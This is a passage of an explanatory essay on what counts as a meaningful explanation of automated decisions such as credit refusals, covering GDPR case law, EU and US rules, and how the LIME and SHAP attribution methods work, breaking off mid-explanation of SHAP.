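# What counts as a meaningful explanation of an algorithmic decision

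## What is being explained, and to whom

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that a model's output makes or strongly shapes. The model is a computer program that takes in information about someone and returns a number or a category. Banks use such models to decide on loans, employers to sort applications, and public agencies to award benefits. The person the decision is about, called the decision subject, usually wants to know the reason when the outcome is bad. Many lawmakers and ethicists hold that the decision subject should then get a meaningful explanation; European data protection law, for instance, grants a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These lawmakers and ethicists disagree about what makes an explanation meaningful, partly because people who ask for an explanation may be asking for different things.

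### From past cases to a refusal

A lender might want to predict which applicants will repay. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) sets out the steps in such a project. The lender starts with data on past borrowers. Someone has to choose which borrowers to include, what outcome to predict, and which features to record. A feature is one item of information about a person that the model takes as input, such as income. The features and outcome chosen are often stand-ins for what developers want to measure. Suresh and Guttag give the example of using arrests to measure crime. A learning procedure then uses the past cases, called the training data, to find how features relate to outcomes. Developers typically try several versions of the model, compare them on cases they have held back, and keep the best.

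The finished model gives each new applicant a score. Somebody has to choose the threshold that turns this score into a decision, yes or no. The institution may then send out a refusal automatically, or it may pass the score to an employee, who can interpret it in ways the designers didn't plan for. Suresh and Guttag note this of judges who receive risk scores about defendants.

An invented lender will serve as the example from here on. It approves applicants who score 60 or more, and it computes the score like this:

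score = 20 + 10 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 5 × open debts + 2 × years of credit history

One applicant earns 3,000 euros a month and has two open debts and five years of credit history. The score is 20 + 30 − 10 + 10 = 50, and the lender refuses the loan. The question "Why was I refused?" can be answered at every stage of this decision.

| Stage | An answer to "why was I refused?" |
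|---|---|
| Data collection | The lender recorded income, debts and credit history, and left out savings. |
| Training | Past borrowers with more open debts repaid less often, so each debt costs five points. |
| Scoring | Your figures add up to 50. |
| Threshold | The lender set the bar at 60. With a bar of 50 you would have had the loan. |
| Action | The lender's staff refuse everyone below the bar and look no further. |

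All five can be true together, and a person who has heard one of them may still reasonably ask for another. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of research on how people explain things to each other, illustrates this with a dialogue. A user asks an imaginary program why it labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs. Asked how it knows that, the program says it counted them. Asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it says that nearly all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". The user then asks why the animal couldn't be an octopus, and the program answers that its only function is to classify arthropods. The four questions concern, in turn, the classification, the measurement, the training data and the purpose of the whole system.

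Most real models are far harder to read than the lender's formula. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that one popular image classifier of the time had about 50 million learned parameters and used some ten billion arithmetic operations to classify a single picture. Nobody can follow a calculation of that size the way they can follow a sum of four numbers.

A prominent exception is SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, which now rates people from 100 to 999 points on twelve criteria. Anyone can add up the points. According to PwC Legal, the twelve criteria replaced roughly 250 data points. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reported that around 25 percent of business customers had switched to the new score, with about half expected to by the end of 2026.

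People whom the agency scores in this way still ask why. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German consumer federation, draws on complaints that reached consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. The cases are striking but do not show how common such complaints are. One man with more than 300,000 euros at hand and no debts objected to his 695 points. Another person, on learning that moving house can affect the score, asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" The published points do not show why it matters. In Princeton CITP's blog post *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?*, the computer scientist Ed Felten separates four complaints that are all described as a missing explanation: the institution is keeping something secret, the model is too complex to follow, its use of some fact defies common sense, or the result seems unjust.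 The question about the flat is a complaint of the third kind, or perhaps the fourth, and more detail about the calculation would not resolve it.

### What kind of explanation

An explanation can cover one decision, which computer scientists call a "local" explanation, or the whole model, which they call a "global" one. In this example, a local explanation is that the applicant's two debts lowered the score by ten points, and the global explanation is the formula. The local explanation is easy to generalize here because each debt lowers the score by five points for every applicant. If the model ignored debts for anyone earning more than 5,000 euros, "open debts lower the score" would still be true of this applicant, but anyone who took it for a general rule would be wrong about higher earners.

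The lender's formula is also an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. When a model is too large for that, institutions can use a post hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. A common method makes many small changes to the applicant's details, records how the score changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare such formulas to Newtonian physics because both are reliable within a certain range and wrong outside it. Engineers know the range, but an applicant who receives the simple formula usually does not, and may mistake the formula for a description of the model itself.

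Cardiff University's blog post *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* (2024) defends simplified explanations. A driver can truthfully explain that the engine died because he forgot the clutch, and leave out the physics. On this view, omitting a detail does harm only if including it would have shown that a different change was the one that would have altered the result. This is closer to the position of Mittelstadt and his co-authors than it looks, since they also accept simplification if the recipient understands its limits. It remains open who checks that the simplification holds in the case at hand, since the applicant has no access to the model and cannot do so.

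A post hoc explanation can therefore be plausible without being faithful. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually determined the output. For example, the lender's letter might cite unstable employment. Lenders do worry about that, so the applicant might well accept it, but the formula has no feature for employment. Miller allows that a convincing explanation could sometimes matter more than the true cause when the aim is to win someone's trust. Gilpin and colleagues call it fundamentally unethical to raise trust with a simplified description whose limits users cannot understand. For decisions about people, Gilpin and colleagues have the stronger position, because an applicant who believes the letter and finds a steadier job at the same pay will still score 50 after reapplying.

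A causal explanation can accurately describe what brought a decision about and still not tell the applicant what they wanted to know. Philosophers distinguish causes from two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is the consideration on which a decision-maker in fact acted. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, whether or not anyone acted on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. If the minister is corrupt, her motivating reason may be that the tax will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

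All three can differ, as they do in the encyclopedia's other example. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the act, her supposed infidelity is what moved him, and nothing counts in favour of killing her, since she was faithful. The same can happen with the loan. Suppose the applicant paid off both debts last month and the lender's file is out of date. The entry in the file explains the score of 50, but the lender, if asked for its reason, would point to the debts. Those debts no longer exist, so they cannot count in favour of refusing, and correcting the entry raises the score to 60, which is enough for the loan.

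These differences are easy to overlook when humans make the decisions. In the comments under the Princeton CITP post, Felten remarks that a judge asked to explain a ruling will give a justification, an argument that the ruling is right. The judge may offer it sincerely even if a sore knee influenced the outcome. With a model, one can at least ask separately how the result came about and whether it is justified.

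### Why this rather than that

Everyday explanations are also contrastive, which bears on what a lender should write in its letter. People ask why something happened rather than something else they expected. Miller calls the thing that happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil, and the right answer depends on the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning.

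The refused applicant may have any of several foils in mind. If the foil is a colleague with the same income and credit history who got the loan with no debts and a score of 60, the explanation is the applicant's debts. If the foil is a loan the applicant got last year with the same figures, when the lender's threshold was 50, the explanation is the change in threshold and has nothing to do with the applicant. Some complaints about SCHUFA take this second form. vzbv reports that one person told the advice centre in Hesse that their score had risen under the old scoring system and fallen sharply a day later under the new one.

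A named foil makes the explainer's work easier, because only the differences between the two cases matter. Without one, the work is harder than it seems. Miller reports the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that "why this rather than not this?" amounts to a request for every cause. A lender answering that question would have to give the whole sum and the threshold. If the applicant names no foil, the lender must either ask what the applicant expected or guess. Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a hidden foil. They make an exception for questions people ask out of curiosity, to see how a fact fits into the world, but refused applicants seldom ask only out of curiosity.

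Explanations are also selective. Miller mentions a few-paragraph story of a fatal car crash in which a researcher counted more than 20 events and 30 causes. People who explain the crash name one or two, and they favor certain kinds of cause. When the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had people complete an "if only" sentence about the crash, those who read that the driver had taken an unusual route home tended to imagine the usual route instead. In other experiments, people preferred causes that somebody could have controlled, and features of the thing being explained over its circumstances.

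In the loan case, these habits favour the lender. The applicant would have scored 60 if the formula had started from 30 instead of 20, so the starting value is as much a cause of the refusal as the two debts are. Hardly anyone would mention it, because people take the starting value for granted but see debts as something abnormal that the applicant could have avoided. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that explainers may exploit this freedom by choosing the explanation least likely to make the recipient question the decision. A lender could do this even if every cause it listed were true.

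Miller also finds that statistical generalisations make poor explanations unless a cause comes with them, which helps with the question about the flat. "People who have recently moved default more often" may be correct, but the person who asked would still want to know what moving has to do with paying.

### Who is asking

Whether a selection is good depends on what the listener intends to do with it. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine decision subjects asking whether they are being treated fairly and what they could do differently next time. The first question can lead to contestation, which means showing that a decision was wrong so that the institution reverses it. The second concerns recourse, the steps a person can take to get a better decision next time. An applicant with two real debts may want recourse, but one whose file is out of date wants to contest the decision and would not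 be helped by advice on paying off debts.

The caseworker has to pass the explanation on. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers who use AI, found that employees who deliver a system's decisions needed explanations they could use in conversations with customers. One complained that the system "kind of leaves us in the dark". Some had to explain decisions that they could neither fully understand nor correct. An explanation that helps an employee operate the software may be useless for explaining a decision to a customer.

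A court deciding whether a single refusal stands needs evidence it can test, such as the figures that went into the formula and the threshold in force on the day, not just a summary the lender wrote afterwards. A regulator looks at the model across thousands of applicants and may find a pattern that isn't visible in any single refusal. According to SCHUFA, banks in Germany can generally adopt the new credit score only after notifying their supervisor and obtaining its approval.

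The public has to decide whether institutions should use such a system at all. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) gave 24 people without technical training a similar decision. Participants heard about either an algorithm that predicts job seekers' chances of employment or a health wristband for the care of the elderly, asked whatever they liked, and then decided whether it should be adopted. Those who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. The sample is small, and none of the participants had just been refused anything. Still, the study suggests that a lender that explains only how its formula works may not answer the questions of the people who are most worried.

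The rival accounts of a meaningful explanation each give priority to one of these needs. On one view, the lender owes the applicant a description of the procedure it actually applied, including the figures it used and how they led to the refusal. On another, it need only give the main factors, such as the two open debts. A third view is that it should tell the applicant what would have changed the outcome, such as an income of 4,000 euros a month. Some people want the reasons that justify refusing a person in this position. Others want an account of the data and training that gave the formula its numbers. And some deny that the lender owes the applicant any explanation.

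## An account of the procedure actually applied

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, lets a refused applicant demand an intelligible account of the procedure that led from their data to the result. Almost seven years later, in a dispute over a cheap phone contract, the EU's highest court confirmed that the regulation contains a right to an explanation.

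### The provisions and the dispute over them

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's data, to give people certain information without being asked. Article 13 covers data the controller collected from the person, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere. Article 15 lets the person request the same information later. Under all three, a person facing an automated decision must receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and "the significance and the envisaged consequences" of the processing.

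Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by statute, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, "express his or her point of view" and "contest the decision". Article 22 does not include a right to an explanation. Only recital 71, part of the preamble, lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" among the safeguards. Courts use recitals to interpret a regulation, but a recital does not create a right by itself.

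Before the regulation took effect, scholars argued over what these provisions meant. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, relied on the phrase about the logic involved to predict that the regulation would "effectively create" such a right. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the features relate to the predictions, so that someone could find out which features matter most or whether minority applicants are less likely to get a loan. They also acknowledged that recitals are not law.

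Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi stressed that weakness in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), noting that the European Parliament had wanted the right in the binding text but the negotiators left it in the recital. On their reading, a company had to describe how its system works in general but did not have to explain a particular decision afterwards. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for instance to contest the decision. They also doubted that explaining the system can be separated so neatly from explaining the decision. The two cannot be separated in the case of the invented lender, because an applicant who has the formula and their own figures can work out the score of 50. The distinction has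 more force for a large model, because nobody could work out an individual's score from a general description short enough to read.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a contract costing ten euros a month to a woman whom the judgment calls CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough.

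CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her. In October 2019, the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company, finding that CK could not understand from its information how it had arrived at her score. The company had told her that it had "given equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data.

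That statement conveys very little. If the invented lender said that it weighted income, debts and credit history equally, the applicant would still not know whether one debt cancels out a thousand euros of monthly income or a single euro, because nobody can interpret a weight without knowing the unit it applies to.

The 2019 decision became final, but the company supplied nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, concluded that the company had already done enough. CK then sued in the Administrative Court of Vienna, which had to determine exactly what the company must hand over. The court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list. The table applies this list to the invented loan and shows how the Court of Justice later treated each item.

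| The expert's minimum | In the loan case | In the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The personal data used for each factor | Income, open debts, years of credit history | Required: the person must understand which data the company used |
| The mathematical formula | The sum that starts from 20 | If complex, not enough alone; the full algorithm is not necessarily required |
| The value given to the person on each factor | +30, −10 and +10 | Not addressed |
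| The intervals within which different data earn the same value | None, since every extra 100 euros of income adds a point | Not addressed |
| Scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after | Other applicants' scores over a year | If the company says these contain other people's data or trade secrets, a court or authority sees them first |

The last item was meant to let CK check whether the company had told her the truth. The Vienna court had reason to doubt that it had, because the score disclosed to her indicated very good credit, yet the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay ten euros a month. The court reasoned that if people cannot check what they are told, any company could send out false information and the right of access would be useless. In February 2022 it asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

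### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice first compared the word "meaningful" across the official languages and found that its sense varies. The Dutch and Portuguese texts refer to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish to information of some importance. The English and German words can mean both that the information is easy to understand and that it is worth having. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It took a similar approach to "logic", for which the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles". Both words appear in the core of the ruling, which lets the person demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to obtain the result.

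The judges then considered the purpose of the right. They held that, for automated decisions, the information mainly serves to let people express their view and contest the decision under Article 22. Someone who doesn't understand the reasons for a decision cannot do either effectively. The Court therefore found in Article 15 "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result in the person's case. This settled the earlier dispute. Wachter and her co-authors had read the regulation as covering only the mechanism. The ruling is much closer to Selbst and Powles, who had also argued that whether information is meaningful depends on what the person can use it for.

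The explanation must also be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible". A company therefore cannot meet its duty by sending a complex mathematical formula, or by describing every step of the process in detail. But the complexity of the model does not excuse the company from explaining. The more complicated the model, the more the company has to leave out, and the more the explanation depends on what it chooses to keep. The invented lender's model is simple, so its letter could include the whole formula, along with the three figures, the points that each added or took away, the total of 50 and the threshold of 60.

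For credit profiles, the Court of Justice suggested that the company could tell people how much different data would have changed the result. In the loan case, it might tell the applicant that an income of 4,000 euros would have been enough. The judges offered this counterfactual explanation as an option and wrote that a national court could find such information "sufficiently transparent and intelligible". Those words concern the form of an explanation, so it is doubtful that one such sentence would meet the company's whole obligation.

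The Vienna court worried about false information, and the ruling distinguishes two things a person may want to check. The first is whether the data are correct. This falls under the ordinary right to see one's own data, which comes from the opening words of Article 15. An applicant whose file wrongly shows two open debts could discover the mistake that way even if the letter contained no useful explanation of the formula. The second is the contradiction between CK's good score and her refusal. If the company had withheld the profile it produced for the phone operator, CK could demand it. If that profile differed from the one she had received, the company had to explain the difference, because it must explain the calculation it actually used.

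Dun & Bradstreet's remaining defence was secrecy. An Austrian statute denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This is sensible, since otherwise the company would be judging its own claim, but the person may have to trust an official's reading of material they will never see.

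### What the ruling leaves open

The judgment does not settle whether an approximation counts. For a large model, a company may be able to offer only a post hoc explanation. Read strictly, "actually applied" excludes an explanation that is plausible but does not reflect how the model reached its decision. The judges did not say how close an approximation has to be, or who would test it.

It is also uncertain how closely the explanation must follow the individual case. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court had earlier accepted disclosure of the weights a system uses across all cases. But those weights may not explain an individual result. In his example, income carries half the weight in general, while credit history decides a particular application. Since the Court of Justice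 wants the result explained as well as the mechanism, general weights alone now look inadequate. However, the judgment contains no instruction to give each person the points they received on each factor, as CK's expert had asked.

The judgment and its press release differ in their short statements of what people must understand. In the English text of the judgment, people must be able to tell which of their data the company used. The press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release isn't binding, but its wording fits the rest of the reasoning better, because someone who knows only that a lender looked at income and debts has not learned much about the lender's procedure.

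The scope of the right causes more trouble in practice, because the right is certain only where the decision is solely automated. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the Court of Justice had already held that a score can be such a decision if another company draws strongly on it. That covers the invented lender, whose staff always follow the score. If an employee weighed the score against other factors and sometimes departed from it, the applicant would have a much weaker claim. The regulation grants the information "at least" in solely automated cases, and the ruling does not specify which other cases, if any, qualify.

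### Authorities and courts since the ruling

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), responded within two weeks with a circular for financial firms. It wrote that a general description of the scoring procedure alone would probably not be enough and that the answer must address the person's own case. It told firms that claim a trade secret to expect to hand the material over, and reminded them that it can impose fines.

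On 28 May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court applied the ruling to another credit agency. It found the agency's account of its automated decisions inadequate, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. The complaint dated from December 2018, so the complainant had waited about six and a half years, a long time for an explanation meant to let someone contest a refusal.

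In a later Austrian case, an energy supplier refused a man a contract because of an automated rating by the credit agency KSV1870. noyb (2025), the privacy organisation that brought the complaint, reports that the authority reprimanded both companies for their lack of transparency and told them to explain their decisions comprehensibly. The authority also found, in the decision noyb has published, that calculating the rating and passing it on had violated the man's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. A good explanation would not have cured that violation, because the right to an explanation and the limits on automated decisions are separate protections.

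German authorities have also fined companies for unexplained refusals, in one case before the ruling. Enforcement Tracker records that the Berlin authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank 300,000 euros in May 2023. The bank had automatically rejected a credit card application from a customer with a high income and a good credit history, and the customer had asked why. Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, said that companies must justify automated decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner", according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision making*. The Hamburg authority's interim report, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025), describes a similar case, in which it fined a financial company 492,000 euros. The company had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit and then failed to give them adequate information. It accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced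 considerably because the company cooperated and improved its process.

Both officials used terms that go beyond procedure. Kamp spoke of justifying decisions, and her Hamburg colleague Thomas Fuchs said that companies must be able to explain the main reasons for them. A customer with a high income who can't get a credit card probably wants a justification, and some scholars argue that the law should demand one. The Court of Justice, however, asked for a true account of what the company did, which a company could give in full even if it revealed a foolish procedure.

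Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since narrowed the right. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit rating in April 2019. A poor rating could lead the company to refuse payment by invoice or instalments automatically, and the lower court thought this possibility entitled him to an explanation. The credit agency objected that it could not owe an explanation merely because it might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to a decision. The judges agreed in substance, holding that there must be a concrete automated decision that affected the person, which the lower court had not established.

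The German appeal court OLG München reasoned similarly on a different question in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025). It saw no basis for an injunction against scoring unless the claimant shows that a decision rested substantially on the score. This requirement is reasonable for someone who received a refusal letter, but harder on a customer who never saw the option to pay by invoice, because only the retailer knows what happened.

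### Two newer European rights

Article 86 of the AI Act (the EU's general law on artificial intelligence) and Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also contain explanation rights, which extend to decisions in which a human took part.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly serious effects | Those based on the output of certain high-risk systems, if the effects are similarly serious | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data |
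| Who explains | The controller, which may be a credit agency | The organisation using the system | The lender |
| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effects on the decision |
| In December 2026 | Applies | Applies on paper, with doubtful effect until December 2027 | Applies through national law |

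Article 86, whose text Górski reproduces, requires "clear and meaningful explanations" but does not define the "main elements of the decision". An employer might satisfy it by naming the two or three considerations that counted most against a job applicant, without describing how the software combined them. That would be less than the Court of Justice requires under the GDPR. But the employer's duty to explain still applies when a manager signs off on the software's recommendation.

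It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amended timetable, as reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, delays only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has applied since the general date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections and takes effect on 2 December 2027. A rejected job applicant can argue that the annex already lists recruitment software and that the legislators chose not to postpone Article 86. The employer can reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk yet. The employer's argument is hard to dismiss, although it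 would leave Article 86 in force for sixteen months with nothing to apply to.

The refused borrower has less need of Article 86, which applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Górski concludes that for credit scoring the Consumer Credit Directive takes its place. Member states had to apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026. Because a directive works through national statutes, a borrower in a country that missed the deadline can't normally enforce it against a private bank. Where the directive does apply, the borrower can obtain a "clear and comprehensible" explanation whenever the assessment involved automated processing, and can also ask a human to review the assessment. Górski finds the required content of the explanation vague. The directive's word "logic" could mean anything from the bare fact that the lender used a model to a complete set of formulas.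 The GDPR uses the same word, so the ruling in CK's case is the obvious guide to its meaning.

### Rules elsewhere

Some other jurisdictions also specify what an explanation must contain. California's privacy regulations, which businesses must follow from January 2027 for significant automated decisions, entitle consumers to learn the outcome and enough of the system's logic to understand how it produced an output about them. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, more closely resembled the rules for notices that US lenders send after refusing credit. It required the principal reasons for the decision, how far the system contributed to it, and what data the system used and from where. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, refers to the main criteria and principles behind the output, as far as explaining them is technically and reasonably possible. That qualification lets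 companies cite complexity as a reason not to explain, which the Court of Justice did not allow. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires organisations to give people information about significant automated decisions and a chance to contest them, but leaves the content of that information largely undefined.

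## The main factors behind the decision

United States federal credit law requires a lender that refuses a borrower to name the few features that counted most against the applicant. The lender does not have to describe its whole procedure. Many people would accept such a list as an explanation, and there is a serious legal argument that it is one.

### What the law asks of human decision-makers

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) reviews when American law requires people to explain their decisions and finds little consistency. A judge who hands down a criminal sentence must give reasons, but nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness. Married couples once had to prove adultery, abuse or desertion to get a divorce and now need no grounds. The required content of an explanation varies much less. Usually, the explanation must say whether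 and how certain factors affected the outcome.

Based on this finding, the group proposed that an explanation should let an observer judge how far a particular input influenced or determined the output. It can name the main factors, establish whether changing one factor would have changed the decision, or account for different decisions in two similar cases. The group thought most people who ask for an explanation want the main factors, which should ideally be listed in order of importance.

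On this view, a model's complexity is a poor reason not to explain its decisions. Courts don't ask loan officers to describe their brain activity, so there is no reason to demand the equivalent from a computer. An investigator who suspects that race affected a loan decision can resubmit the application with only the race changed. If the outcome changes too, the investigator has what the law needs without looking inside the model, so the company's trade secrets are safe. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore recommended holding AI systems, for now, to the standard that already applies to humans.

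The argument is good but limited, because much of the law behind it concerns lawsuits, where the person demanding an explanation has usually produced some evidence of wrongdoing first and can keep asking questions if the answer is evasive. A borrower who is refused a loan receives only one letter, so a list of factors that would work well as a first answer in a dispute may not be enough.

### The American refusal letter

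The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. A set of rules called Regulation B puts the act into practice. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the part of Regulation B on refusals published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. If the lender refuses, its letter, known as an adverse action notice, must either state the specific reasons, including the principal ones, or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, so the invented lender could not just report a score of 50 against a threshold of 60.

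Borrowers need no evidence of a mistake to get these reasons, unlike the plaintiffs in the review by Doshi-Velez and her co-authors. Congress wanted to make lenders less inclined to discriminate by requiring them to explain their decisions, and to help applicants learn where they fell short. The legislative history of the act's 1976 amendments, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, mentions people who would benefit from learning that they were denied credit because of their short residence in the area or a recent change of job.

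The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one, even if it looks odd, as in the commentary's example of "age of automobile". But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. It may write "length of residence" and leave the applicant to infer that the residence was too short.

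Lenders can use a printed checklist with entries such as "length of employment" and "limited credit experience", but they must not just tick the closest entry. According to the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would misdescribe what it considered.

To pick the reasons from a scoring system, the lender compares the applicant with other applicants. Under the commentary, the lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of those who scored at or slightly above the minimum passing score, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. The rule leaves so much open that a broad array of explanations could satisfy it, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan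 note in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019).

### Two circulars and their withdrawal

The commentary is written for systems that give each factor its own score, which many newer models don't do. The CFPB addressed these models in two circulars. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), says that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are so complex that the lenders struggle to identify those reasons.

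Under the second, from 2023, a lender could not rely on a reason printed on the checklists if it failed to reflect what the lender's model had actually used. The text in the Federal Register (2024) also separates these reasons from the "key factors" behind a credit score, which lenders must disclose under a different statute. Key factors explain why a credit agency's score was low, but not why a particular lender, which may have considered much else, denied the application.

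The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, the day the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents. In a passage that America's Credit Unions reproduces in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". But it said that it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

Lenders no longer have the circulars' explicit warning that complexity is no defence, but the duty to explain refusals remains because it comes from Regulation B. The regulation still requires specific principal reasons, its commentary still requires those reasons to be accurate, and neither makes an exception for complicated models. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July, but according to its own summary, the amendments concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants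 and special credit programmes, not refusal letters.

### How LIME works

The usual way to get the reasons for a decision out of a model is feature attribution, which gives each feature a number measuring how much it raised or lowered the output. The two standard methods are LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, and SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Both feed the model altered inputs, so neither requires knowledge of its internal structure.

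LIME is the best-known version of the approach that fits a simple formula around a single case:

1. Create a large number of imaginary applicants by randomly varying the real applicant's features.
2. Run each of them through the model and record the score.
3. Give each imaginary applicant a weight, which is larger the more closely they resemble the real one.
4. Fit a simple formula to the recorded scores, usually a weighted sum of a few features, so that errors on the heavily weighted cases cost the most.
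5. Report the numbers in that formula as the explanation.

In symbols, step 4 is to find the simple formula g that minimizes the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² while using few features. Here z is an imaginary applicant, f(z) is the model's score for z, g(z) is the simple formula's score, and π(z) is the weight.

For the invented lender, LIME should recover the lender's own formula, which is already a weighted sum. The result would be 10 points for each thousand euros of income, −5 for each debt and 2 for each year of history. Income has the largest weight here, but the ranking depends on the units. If the lender recorded income in hundreds of euros, its weight would drop to 1 and income would move from first place to last, although no applicant's score would change. A common remedy is to measure every feature in units of its typical spread across applicants, but the ranking then depends on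 who the other applicants are.

A second difficulty is that LIME's result depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose again that the model takes off 5 points per debt but ignores debts for anyone earning more than 5,000 euros, and that an applicant earns just under that. If half the weight falls on imaginary applicants above the threshold and half on those below, LIME will report about −2.5 points per debt, although the model only ever takes off 5 points or none. A narrower neighbourhood would bring the figure closer to −5, but LIME does not specify how narrow it should be.

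### How SHAP works

SHAP starts from a comparison case and moves to the applicant one feature at a time. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint enterprise among its members. In the version that is easiest to follow, the steps are these:

1. Choose a comparison applicant and compute their score.
2. Replace their features with the real applicant's, one after another, and note how much the score changes each time.
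3. Do the same for every possible order of the features.
4. Average the changes that belong to each feature.

The formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, n is the number of features, and S is a group of features that are switched to the applicant's values before feature i. The size of that group is |S|. The sign Σ means adding up the results for every group S that does not contain i, including the empty group. An exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller one down to 1, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The score v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and all others keep the comparison's values, so the second bracket is the change in output when feature i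 is switched too.

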